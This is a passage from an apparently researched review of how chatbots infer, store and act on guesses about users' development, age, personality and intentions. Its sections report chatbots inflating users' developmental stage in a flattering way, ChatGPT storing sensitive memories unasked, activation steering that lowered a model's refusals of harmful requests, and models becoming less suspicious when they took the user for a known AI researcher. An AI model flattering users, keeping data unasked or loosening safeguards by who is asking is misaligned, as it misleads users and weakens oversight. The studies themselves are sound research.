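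Two trained human raters, given 46 of the same cases, agreed closely with each other but matched the intended stage only 65% of the time. The model matched it every time, probably because the simulated answers were unnaturally consistent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the stems one at a time, it rated nearly every answer from a simulated Stage 4 person as Stage 4. Real people's answers varied from one stem to the next.

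The harder test used 83 real people recruited through email lists. They lived in 19 countries, their average age was 32, and about 80% used a chatbot every day. Three raters with basic training in Kegan's theory scored each person. All three agreed on 23 people, two of the three agreed on another 52, and all three disagreed on the remaining eight. Their agreement beyond chance, with no credit for near misses, was 0.31, which researchers usually call fair.

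The combined results of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the raters' stage exactly in 46.3% of cases. The weighted kappa was 0.49, about the same as between the two raters who agreed least. The models came within half a stage in 82.9% of cases, but answering "3/4" for everyone would have done so for 84% of the 75 people on whom at least two raters agreed, because 63 of them were at Stage 3, 3/4 or 4.

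When the models were wrong on the questionnaire, they usually guessed too low. Their average was 3.44, against 3.62 for the human raters.

### A stage guessed from chat history

When participants asked their own regular chatbots to estimate their stage from past conversations, the error was in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high on average. Among the 69 people who had this estimate and both questionnaire scores, the chatbots' average was 4.15, compared with 3.67 from the human raters and 3.53 from the models that read the questionnaire. Kappa between the chatbots and the human raters was 0.02, so they agreed barely more than expected by chance. Their ratings differed by at least a full stage in 41% of cases.

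Some chatbots declined to answer. Of the 39 people who asked ChatGPT, nine got no stage.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the inflation to the conversational medium. This is plausible, because people use chatbots to compare plans and justify decisions, and such messages can suggest that they have firm standards of their own. Their doubts about what friends will think may never come up. But the study also used different graders for the two kinds of text. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the questionnaires, while a mixture of chatbots graded the histories, each giving the result to its own user. The histories also included the chatbots' replies, which may have affected their assessments. Researchers could separate these explanations by having one model grade both kinds of text, with the chatbots' replies removed.

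### Education, culture and rank

Stage scores may partly measure schooling and eloquence. Among Madl and Cook-Greuter's 851 people, an index of language complexity correlated with stage at 0.88, or 0.56 with the number of words held constant. They reply that length therefore cannot fully explain the correlation, that complexity alone found the right stage for only 63% of people, and that late-stage answers can be deliberately simple. These points are fair, but controlling for word count does not control for education or vocabulary, and the researchers accept that eloquence linked to education could still play a part. A better test would compare people with equal verbal ability. *Brain Structure and Functional Connectivity Correlate with Psychosocial Development* included a separate reading test, which would make such a comparison possible.

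Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues strengthens the objection. They had 29 language models complete the questionnaire as themselves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave mostly one-word answers, scored at Stage 2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored at Stage 5. Newer models generally scored higher. The researchers do not claim that language models have developmental stages. If the models have none, then fluent writing was enough to raise a score by three stages. A person's score might also rise because they write fluently or because a chatbot polished their answers.

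The theories also come from Western psychology. Both treat the move from following a group to following one's own standards as progress, so a person from a community that prizes loyalty to elders could score lower for expressing that community's ideals. Defenders can answer that the tests score reasoning rather than conclusions, as with the person who thought hard about the family's customs and kept them. In Cook-Greuter's theory, people also reconnect with others at later stages, after a period of separation.

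In practice, it is hard to separate how people reason from what they conclude. One of the automated system's 75 rubrics, on motivation, gives low ratings to answers about status or material gain and high ratings to answers about compassion or universal principles. In Schwartz's theory, this means favouring universalism and benevolence over power and achievement, so two people who reason equally well but want different things would get different ratings.

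Evidence from other cultures is limited. Osin and colleagues gave a Russian version of Loevinger's test to 364 people and found the full range of stages. However, about 88% of the participants were students or had higher education, so the study does little to separate the effects of culture from those of schooling. Xiao and colleagues recruited people in many countries but gave everyone the sentence stems in English.

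Another complaint is that stages rank people. Loevinger denied that a later stage meant better mental health, except at the very bottom of the scale, and the evidence largely supports her. Osin and colleagues report that correlations between stage and well-being rarely reach 0.20, and their own study found only a weak link. One explanation is that people at later stages are more aware of conflicts and may find it harder to fit in.

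That answers the objection that the theory treats later stages as happier. But people can still read the scale as a ranking of people, and the field's own language encourages them to. Madl and Cook-Greuter call their measures indicators of maturity and cite research linking later stages to better leadership. An employer who learned that one candidate was a "Strategist" and another a "Diplomat" (older names for stages 5 and 3) would be unlikely to see the labels as neutral. Madl and Cook-Greuter themselves recommend using such scores only in research and low-stakes settings, with a human reviewing any decision that matters. Xiao and colleagues go further and treat a stage as a property of a set of answers, not of the person who wrote them.

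Because the stages are ranked, an inflated stage can flatter the user. The chatbots typically placed people who were between Stages 3 and 4 just above Stage 4, which tells them that they think for themselves and depend less than most people on others' approval. Few users would object, since people tend to accept pleasant descriptions of themselves whether or not they are accurate. Users also couldn't easily check their stage, as they could a chatbot's guess about their job, because identifying a stage takes a trained rater.

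The mistake could also affect how a chatbot treats a user. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people whose answers fit Stage 3 may take up a model's output differently from people who judge it by their own standards. A system that overestimated a user's stage might state its opinion with fewer caveats, assuming the user would weigh it independently. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens.

### Age prediction

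Age is a much simpler kind of developmental stage. ChatGPT already estimates whether each user is under 18 and changes its behaviour accordingly.

OpenAI began introducing its age prediction system in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, also lists the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change later, so an adult may suddenly lose access to the ordinary version after months of using it.

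Since August 2026, accounts that the system classifies as under 18 have moved to ChatGPT for Teens. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version does not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It also limits content such as graphic violence and extreme dieting, and shows no advertisements. Users can see their age category in the settings. Adults misclassified as under 18 can send a live selfie or a government document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the selfie or document within seven days. Once Persona has confirmed their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

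The system can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, an earlier statement of the plan, acknowledges that even advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and says that ChatGPT will treat a user as under 18 when it is not confident. This protects more minors but puts more adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were annoyed at being placed there and at having to hand over more personal information to get out.

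*Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age-prediction system took minors for adults 12% of the time. The Decoder, citing the same report, says about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would have misclassified about 12 million. The error rate caused particular concern because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that could write erotica. OpenAI has since postponed the mode indefinitely.

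OpenAI's help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect" and gives no error rate for adults. Even a low rate would affect many people, because ChatGPT has far more adult users than minors. Suppose it has a billion weekly users, 900 million of them adults. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of the adults as minors, that would affect 45 million people. If it also correctly flagged 88 million minors, about a third of the people it flagged would be adults.

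The 12% figure predates ChatGPT for Teens. In a more recent test, *Youth AI Safety Institute's ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers opened accounts as adults and used them repeatedly over many days. The age-prediction system did not switch any of the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The test does not give an error rate for real teenagers, whose accounts would have a longer history and different hours of use.

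## How a guess becomes a stored profile

A guess about a user can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. The system may save it as a sentence and reuse it for months. Or the guess may exist only as numbers inside the model while it writes a reply, and users normally can't see those numbers.

### From a remark to a stored sentence

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked ChatGPT for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored the statement "User likes Nirvana." The inference is plausible, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else's party.

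ChatGPT saves memories about a user with a tool named "bio", which it can call while it answers. If the model identifies something in a message that may be useful later, it writes a short statement and passes it to the tool, which adds it to the user's account. In a later conversation, the system can supply the statement to the model along with the new message. For example, a user who mentions liking grunge may get a lot of it when they ask for a birthday playlist six months later.

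A system may also change a stored sentence before using it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes in general terms how a system may, for each request, select from what it has stored, transform it or compute something new from it. "User likes Nirvana" could become "prefers 1990s rock" for a playlist and "probably over 40" for a question about pensions. Reading the stored sentences therefore doesn't always reveal what influenced a reply.

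When a model stores a guess about a user, it usually leaves out the uncertainty. "User is vegetarian" may repeat what someone said, while "User likes Nirvana" is an inference, but both are written as facts. The model that wrote the entry had the original message, which showed how weak the evidence was. A model that later receives only the entry has no sign that it was a guess. An entry such as "asked for bands like Nirvana, may like them" would keep both the evidence and the doubt in only a few more words.

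### Two thousand memories

Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested copies of their data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request. The researchers searched the messages that triggered the entries for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found 84 matches. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the search could have missed requests that used other words. The terms the paper lists are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. An OpenAI help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, described saved memories as details that users had "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI's current description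 also includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful.

GPT-4o labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the categories the GDPR specially protects, such as health and religion. About a third of participants had health information in their memories. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive information unless asked. But 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 144, and only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. If the labels are right, ChatGPT stored at least 60 sensitive entries without being asked.

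The 28% is a rough estimate, however, because the labels are not very reliable. On a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with two of the researchers 74% of the time on average, while the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time. If people applied these labels as rarely as GPT-4o did, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them about 82% of the time.

GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of entries, and it agreed with the researchers on this label 93% of the time. Some of these entries are intimate, such as one recording a fear of failure in career decisions. But 73% of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that covers any preference or goal, including a taste in music. Only 14% recorded emotions. The written profile mostly lists what people want, and contains far less about their Big Five traits.

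### What "84% grounded" means

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. The figure comes from word overlap, the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the text the researchers compared it with. It depends heavily on how much text they included:

| Text compared with the memory | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
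| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from all past conversations | 84% |

The last two rows include sentences that ChatGPT wrote. "User likes Nirvana" shares only the word "Nirvana" with the request for similar bands. If ChatGPT had once stored "User likes Thai food", that memory would supply the words "User likes" and raise the overlap to 100%, with no new evidence about music. The researchers suggest that old memories may influence new ones, which would explain the jump from 70% to 84%. ChatGPT's habit of reusing stock phrases would also explain it.

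In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see. Still, more than a fifth of the memories were not simply things the user had said, and nothing in their wording marked them as conclusions.

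### Rewording the question

The same researchers built a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users what a chatbot might store about them and suggests a less revealing question. They showed three open models examples of messages and the memories ChatGPT had made from them, until the models could predict new memories reasonably well. The models also learned to rewrite messages without references to the user. For instance, they turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis.

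The researchers tested the rewording on 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the reworded version revealed less about the user in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on how the rewording model had learned the task. They also found the answers remained useful in about nine cases out of ten.

They did not test whether ChatGPT would store less after receiving the new versions, and one of their own examples suggests it might not. A user asked what a sentence by Schopenhauer meant, without mentioning themselves, and ChatGPT stored that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject. It could likewise store that someone is exploring ways to quit cannabis, even if their question doesn't mention them.

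### What ChatGPT keeps now

ChatGPT's memory has changed since the researchers collected these entries, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024. A year later it added "dreaming", a background process that reads many past chats and works out what to remember. The system OpenAI began releasing in June 2026 relies mainly on an improved version of this process. It also revises memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

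According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests check whether ChatGPT correctly uses facts and preferences from earlier chats, so a system could do well on them and still draw poor conclusions about someone's character.

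OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the help page as it stood in late 2026, lists what the system may draw on: past chats, saved memories, the user's own standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a memory summary, and a "Sources" list may appear below a personalised answer. To remove something completely, they may have to delete it in several places:

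| What the user does | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat disappears | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to it less | The original chat, file or email |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes and memory stops | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns memory on again |
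| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and saved memories |

The summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and Sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. The older system kept a list of separate entries that users could check one by one and researchers could count. Some users can still switch back to it. Users who don't want a chat remembered can open a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories, and can choose whether it uses existing ones. OpenAI makes an exception for limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

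Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have memory too, as Dash and colleagues note, but the controls above are ChatGPT's.

### A profile that nobody writes down

A model can still infer things about the user during a conversation when memory is turned off. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether, for example, the model is treating the user as a woman.

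Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to infer users' details from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta model from 2023. They had no real conversations labelled with those details, so they used language models to generate about 13,900, each with a user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained the probes on the activations at its last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on generated conversations held back from training.

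This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore shifted the activations towards one group or another while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 matched two answers to the correct groups for at least 93% of the questions. In one case, the model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that there were no direct flights when the researchers shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status.

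They then built a dashboard that displayed the four guesses beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 65 and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was lower for women (59%) than for men (70%).

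Even a wrong guess could explain an odd answer. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and saw on the dashboard that the model had classified him as a woman. When he set his status to low, the model shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Some were uncomfortable seeing the guesses, but participants overall strongly wanted to see them.

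### Reading the model's own guess

Probes trained on artificial text may not work on real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. One set of probes, trained on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user, scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Chen and colleagues' training conversations were more realistic than these prompts, but still invented.

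In Holmov and colleagues' own method, one copy of a model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, emotional state and whether the user means harm. A second copy gets the same questions without the conversation. A matrix A compresses the first copy's activation, h, into 128 numbers, v = Ah, and a matrix B converts these into Bv, which is added to the second copy's activation. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match the first's as closely as possible, so the 128 numbers have to carry what the first copy inferred about the user.

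Probes on these numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. The score measures how well the probes recover the model's guess about the user, which may be wrong. Changing the numbers also changed the guess. In Llama-3.1-8B, this switched 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% when the researchers altered the full activations in a similar way. Changing the numbers also switched 37% of answers about other attributes, so the guesses are not fully separate.

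When they had little information about a user, all three models assumed a middle-income European man with no strong political views and no bad intentions, but they were confident only about the intentions. Zaman and Garimella found that a larger Llama model also tended to guess "male" from chat logs.

A model's guess about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% of the same requests after the researchers shifted its representation of the user from adversarial towards benign. Shifting its representation of the user's gender had no more effect than a random change. The models also represented hostility, distrust of AI and low tolerance for AI errors in almost the same direction as bad intent. Someone who merely distrusts chatbots might therefore look more like an attacker to the model, though the study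 did not test whether such people get more refusals.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found that telling a model to ignore the user's demographics sometimes increased stereotyping. Suppressing an internal signal that tracks personalisation worked as well as the instruction or better, but ordinary users cannot do that.

Evidence also comes from much larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They used this method to find out why early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken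 the user for a native Russian speaker well before it switched to Russian. The cause was faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The descriptions often get details wrong, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied models' behaviour rather than their activations in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026). When models such as Claude Sonnet 5 inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher, they sometimes became less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and reported less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied with the model and the researcher it identified.

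### From one score to many

A model can also use a few guesses to produce many more. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Liu, Lu and colleagues gave language models 816 Chinese adults' answers to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and had the models predict each person's answers to nine others, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and coping.

The researchers mainly tested whether the predicted scores correlated with one another as people's real scores did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two sets of correlations closely followed the same pattern (R² = 0.92), but the model's were about 1.42 times as strong. Two scales that correlated at 0.40 in people's answers would correlate at about 0.57 in the model's. This result describes the group and does not show that the predictions for any one person were accurate.

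Noise in questionnaires weakens real correlations, and Liu and colleagues argue that the models filter it out. The human questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.75, so removing the noise would strengthen correlations by about a third. That would explain much of the models' exaggeration. Models that exaggerated more also predicted individuals better, so the exaggeration may do little harm when the starting scores are people's own answers.

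A chatbot often starts from a guess instead. Suppose its estimate of neuroticism correlates at 0.12 with the truth, the average across traits in Peters and colleagues' plain-assistant chats, and neuroticism correlates at 0.5 with anxiety. If the estimate's errors are unrelated to anxiety, an anxiety score derived from it will correlate with real anxiety at 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. Such a score would place about 52% of people on the correct side of the average.

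Derived scores can look convincing because they agree with one another. If a system labels an office worker as anxious because she mentions rewriting handover notes three times, it may then infer stress, low resilience and difficulty with uncertainty. A later model could treat these four statements as separate pieces of evidence, though they all rest on the same remark.

Deleting the original guess might not be enough to correct the profile. Liu and colleagues found that a short written summary of someone's personality worked almost as well as the 20 answers behind it. The three remaining statements about the office worker could lead a model to infer "anxious" again. To prevent this, a system would have to record which statements it derived from which, and delete them together.

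## Presenting several interpretations instead of one

If the system had instead recorded that the office worker "rewrote the handover notes three times, perhaps from anxiety, perhaps because the manager is hard to please," a later model would have had less reason to add stress and low resilience to the profile. These two explanations are competing interpretations because both fit the text and the evidence does not settle which is right. Most guesses about a user's character have alternatives like this, and simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to establish any one of them.

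### Three explanations for blunt messages

A user whose first few messages to a chatbot are blunt may be low in agreeableness, short of time or writing in a second language. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the system gives the three explanations prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 before reading any messages. It also needs a likelihood for each explanation, which is the probability of blunt messages if that explanation is true.

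To apply Bayes' rule, the system multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. For low agreeableness, the product is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The three products add up to 0.495, so the new probability is 0.15/0.495, or about 0.30.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of blunt messages | Probability after them | Likelihood of a long, warm message | Probability after that too |
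|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Time pressure | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second language | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

Blunt messages fit low agreeableness best, but they raise its probability by only five percentage points, because the other explanations predict them almost as well. A system that named the best-fitting explanation would have a 70% chance of being wrong.

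Then the user writes one long, warm message. Someone who is short of time will sometimes have a free evening, so they are five times as likely to write such a message as someone low in agreeableness. This message changes the probabilities far more than the blunt ones did because the explanations differ more in how likely they make it. The leading explanation still has a 31% chance of being wrong.

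If the system repeated the first step for ten blunt messages, treating each as independent evidence, the probability of low agreeableness would rise to 0.76. But if the user wrote all ten before the same deadline, together they provide little more evidence than one message would. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although a disagreeable person can also be in a hurry.

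The result also depends on which explanations are on the list. Many people skip courtesies when they write to software. Suppose the system adds that explanation with a prior of 0.20 and a likelihood of 0.9, and shrinks the other priors in proportion. The probability of low agreeableness given the blunt messages is then 0.21 instead of 0.30.

### How models handle ambiguity now

When a social situation is ambiguous, language models rarely leave its interpretation open. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about such situations, such as a supervisor who had been cold in two meetings for no stated reason. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. Only 9 of the 72 replies (12.5%) preserved the uncertainty.

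The other replies settled on one interpretation in several ways, often more than one. In 29 replies, the model gave a single account of what had happened. In 63, it recommended a next step that made sense only under one interpretation. There were also 63 replies that used words like "maybe" but built the whole answer around one explanation. The standard was strict, since one piece of advice that depended on a single interpretation was enough to disqualify a reply. A single researcher did the coding.

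The models also developed the user's suspicion more often when the prompt was in the first person (36% of replies) than when it was about someone else (19%). With third-person prompts, they more often replaced the suspicion with a different but equally definite account (17%, compared with 8% for first-person prompts), so agreeing with the user is only part of the problem.

Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, examined what happens when a user keeps asking. Their test, MentalLoom, contains 604 invented episodes in which another person's behaviour towards the user could be friendly or unfriendly. Eight open models discussed each episode over four turns, and the user never added any facts about it. Another model then labelled how certain each explanation sounded. These are the average results when the user said nothing about their mental health:

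| What the user asked for | Possible | Likely | Highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many explanations as the model could think of | 94% | 2% | 5% |
| What the model thought explained the behaviour | 54% | 45% | 2% |
| The same, because the user still felt unsettled | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| The same, because the user needed a clear answer | 61% | 34% | 5% |

The models were more certain at the end than at the start, but their certainty did not rise steadily. Most of the increase came when the user switched from asking for a list to asking for an opinion, and the models then became more tentative again. A fairer test is to give a model the last request with and without the earlier conversation. When Fong and colleagues did this, the models were more certain with the conversation, although it contained no new evidence about the event.

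The models also varied widely around these averages. By the last turn, DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled 6% of its explanations as merely possible, while Llama 3.3 70B still labelled 92% that way. Most of the highly certain explanations came from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron-3-Super. None of the eight is among the leading models of December 2026.

The explanations also changed with what users disclosed about themselves. When the user mentioned symptoms of depression before describing the same event, the share of negative explanations in the first reply rose from 30% to 39%. But the share suggesting that the other person thought well of the user also rose slightly, from 18% to 21%.

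### From other people to the user

Both studies concern interpretations of someone other than the user, who isn't there to object. A user can object, and a chatbot may have hundreds of their messages to draw on, but it is also trying to please the person it is describing. The rates in these studies therefore can't be applied to interpretations of the user. The tendency to settle on one explanation probably still applies, because the chatbot is still explaining behaviour whose cause isn't given in the text.

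*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence from 80 American adolescents who had a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and donated their private Instagram messages. Ten open models read a month of each person's messages and predicted that person's answers to eight questionnaires.

The models did best on behavior that takes place in messages. With the better search method, their predictions correlated at 0.38 with how often participants said they discussed mental health online. For social support, the correlation was -0.22. One model found friends offering help in a participant's messages and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the participant had reported 0. The messages showed that friends had offered support, but not that the participant felt supported, and someone in serious trouble may receive many such offers.

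Models also drew conclusions from what participants didn't mention. One gave a participant 0 for problematic internet use because it found no message linking social media to anxiety or to avoiding other activities. The participant's own score was 3.33. A chatbot that reads a user's history could make either mistake.

### Separating what was said from what it may mean

Ding and colleagues suggest that a system should report separately what it observed, what it inferred and what the evidence does not establish. For the blunt user, the observation is that most messages contain fewer than ten words and no greeting. The inference is that the user may be in a hurry. The evidence does not establish whether the user is like this with other people. Yuan and colleagues recommend a similar separation, but neither group has tested its proposal yet.

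Psychotherapists also tell people things about themselves that those people did not say, and they make a related distinction between reflecting and interpreting. Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, worked with licensed psychologists to sort what therapists do into ten "moves". In one, the therapist reflects or summarises what the client said without adding a new explanation, as in "You felt trapped and overwhelmed, and then you shut down." In another, the therapist interprets by offering a hypothesis about a meaning, cause or pattern. The paper's example starts with "I wonder if" and suggests that the client withdraws to avoid an expected rejection. Therapists may also ask how the client felt about a remark, and admit that they moved too fast.

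Even professionals find it hard to distinguish reflecting from interpreting. When five psychologists labelled therapy transcripts, their agreement beyond chance was 0.65 for reflections and similar remarks but only 0.45 for interpretations. Models may also interpret more often when nobody guides them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted more often than human therapists when it led simulated sessions from the start. Baldo and colleagues describe what therapists do, but they do not claim to know how often therapists should interpret.

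A phrase like "I wonder if" does not by itself make an interpretation tentative. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of hedge attached to single explanations. In therapy, the client can reject the hypothesis and the therapist can drop it. The hedge makes no difference if a chatbot says "I wonder if you're anxious" and then stores "user is anxious".

Quoting the evidence shows users where an interpretation came from, but it does not make the interpretation well founded. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how three small models judged symptoms from interviews about depression, using 87 cases. With a plain prompt, 48% to 49% of all their judgments matched the clinical label even though the interview lacked enough evidence for it. When the models also had to find a decisive quotation, the figure was 47% to 54%, so the requirement did not help.

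Making the models first check whether the evidence was sufficient lowered the figure to between 21% and 40%, but they then answered only 35% to 68% of the cases. The standard for sufficient evidence came mainly from other language models, though the overall pattern held when Xu and colleagues rescored the results against human judgments.

The same paper sets out three checks for any quotation: whom the words describe, what period they cover and whether the speaker later took them back. "My mother can't sleep at all," for example, is not evidence that the speaker has insomnia. In the family farm case, checking whom the words describe would keep the father's values out of the writer's profile.

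### Choosing the rivals and testing them

A list of explanations should include the writer's circumstances as well as their character, which psychologists call situational and dispositional explanations. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports biases in how Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma use the two kinds. Adding the writer's goal and the context of the message to the prompt reduced the bias and improved the models' performance. A chatbot often has both pieces of information. If a user has mentioned a deadline, the explanations for their short messages should include it.

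The interpretations must also make different predictions about what the user writes. For a blunt user, "you're direct", "you're efficient" and "you value clarity" are too similar, because no message would support one and count against the others. Time pressure and low agreeableness can be told apart, because a hurried person's messages should soften after the deadline.

The system can then say what evidence would distinguish these interpretations, or ask the user a question such as "Were you in a hurry this morning?", to which the interpretations predict different answers. Asking "Do you like people to be clear?" would not help, since almost everyone would say yes. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), a study of programming tools, gives some support for offering choices. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the program they wanted 38% more accurately than questions that made them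 work out its output for a given input. But they knew what they wanted the program to do, whereas a user may not know why they sound blunt.

For the same reason, a user's correction carries more weight for some claims than for others. Whether a user felt supported depends partly on what they say, by the meaning of the word, but their answer about whether they are agreeable is another self-report, with the faults that self-reports have. Users can also accept the model's interpretation too easily, as one man in the study of the chatbot Day did when he read the model's reasoning. It would be safer to ask for the user's own account before showing them the model's.

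### Ranges instead of points

A range can show how uncertain a score is. At the correlation of 0.44 that GPT-4 reached when it chose its own questions, that range is wide. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a user's estimated extraversion is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people. The best guess for their questionnaire score is only 0.44 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of √(1 - 0.44²), or about 0.90 standard deviations. An 80% range extends 1.28 times that error in each direction, from the 24th percentile to the 94th. The user is probably more extraverted than average, but the range includes scores clearly below average.

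Some systems track uncertainty as a conversation goes on. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that builds a "digital twin" of a user from 22 characteristics. Each time the model estimates a characteristic, it also outputs a confidence score c from 0 to 1. The system treats the estimate as a measurement with variance 1 - c (minimum 0.001) and averages it with the earlier estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

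Suppose the earlier estimate of agreeableness is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.04, and a blunt message produces a new estimate of 0.20. If the model's confidence is 0.9, the new estimate has a variance of 0.1, so the weights are 25 and 10 and the average falls to 0.41. If the confidence is 0.5, the average falls only to 0.48.

This method is only as good as the stated confidence. Piastra and Catellani's results for personality were discouraging on that point, and *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites several studies in which models were overconfident. Another weakness is that the formula shrinks the variance with every new estimate, even if the estimates contradict one another. If a user were warm on Monday and cold on Tuesday, the formula would produce a narrow range around the middle.

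Lin and colleagues therefore add a technique called conformal prediction, which checks a model's probabilities against cases where the correct label is known. Researchers record the probability the model gave to each correct label, then choose a cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new user, the system lists every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the user resembles the people in the test cases, the list should contain the correct label about 90% of the time.

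With a cut-off of 0.15, for example, a system would list all three explanations after the blunt messages and drop low agreeableness only after the warm one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the lists contained the correct label 92% to 98% of the time, slightly above the target rate. Those percentages mean little without the length of the lists, because a list of every possible label always contains the correct one. The technique also needs cases with known answers. Researchers can get questionnaire scores for this purpose, but they have no reliable record of why people wrote bluntly across thousands of cases.

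### "Not enough evidence"

When the list contains every label or the range covers most of the scale, the system should be able to report the result as unknown, as *Value Faces* does with its "no data" option.

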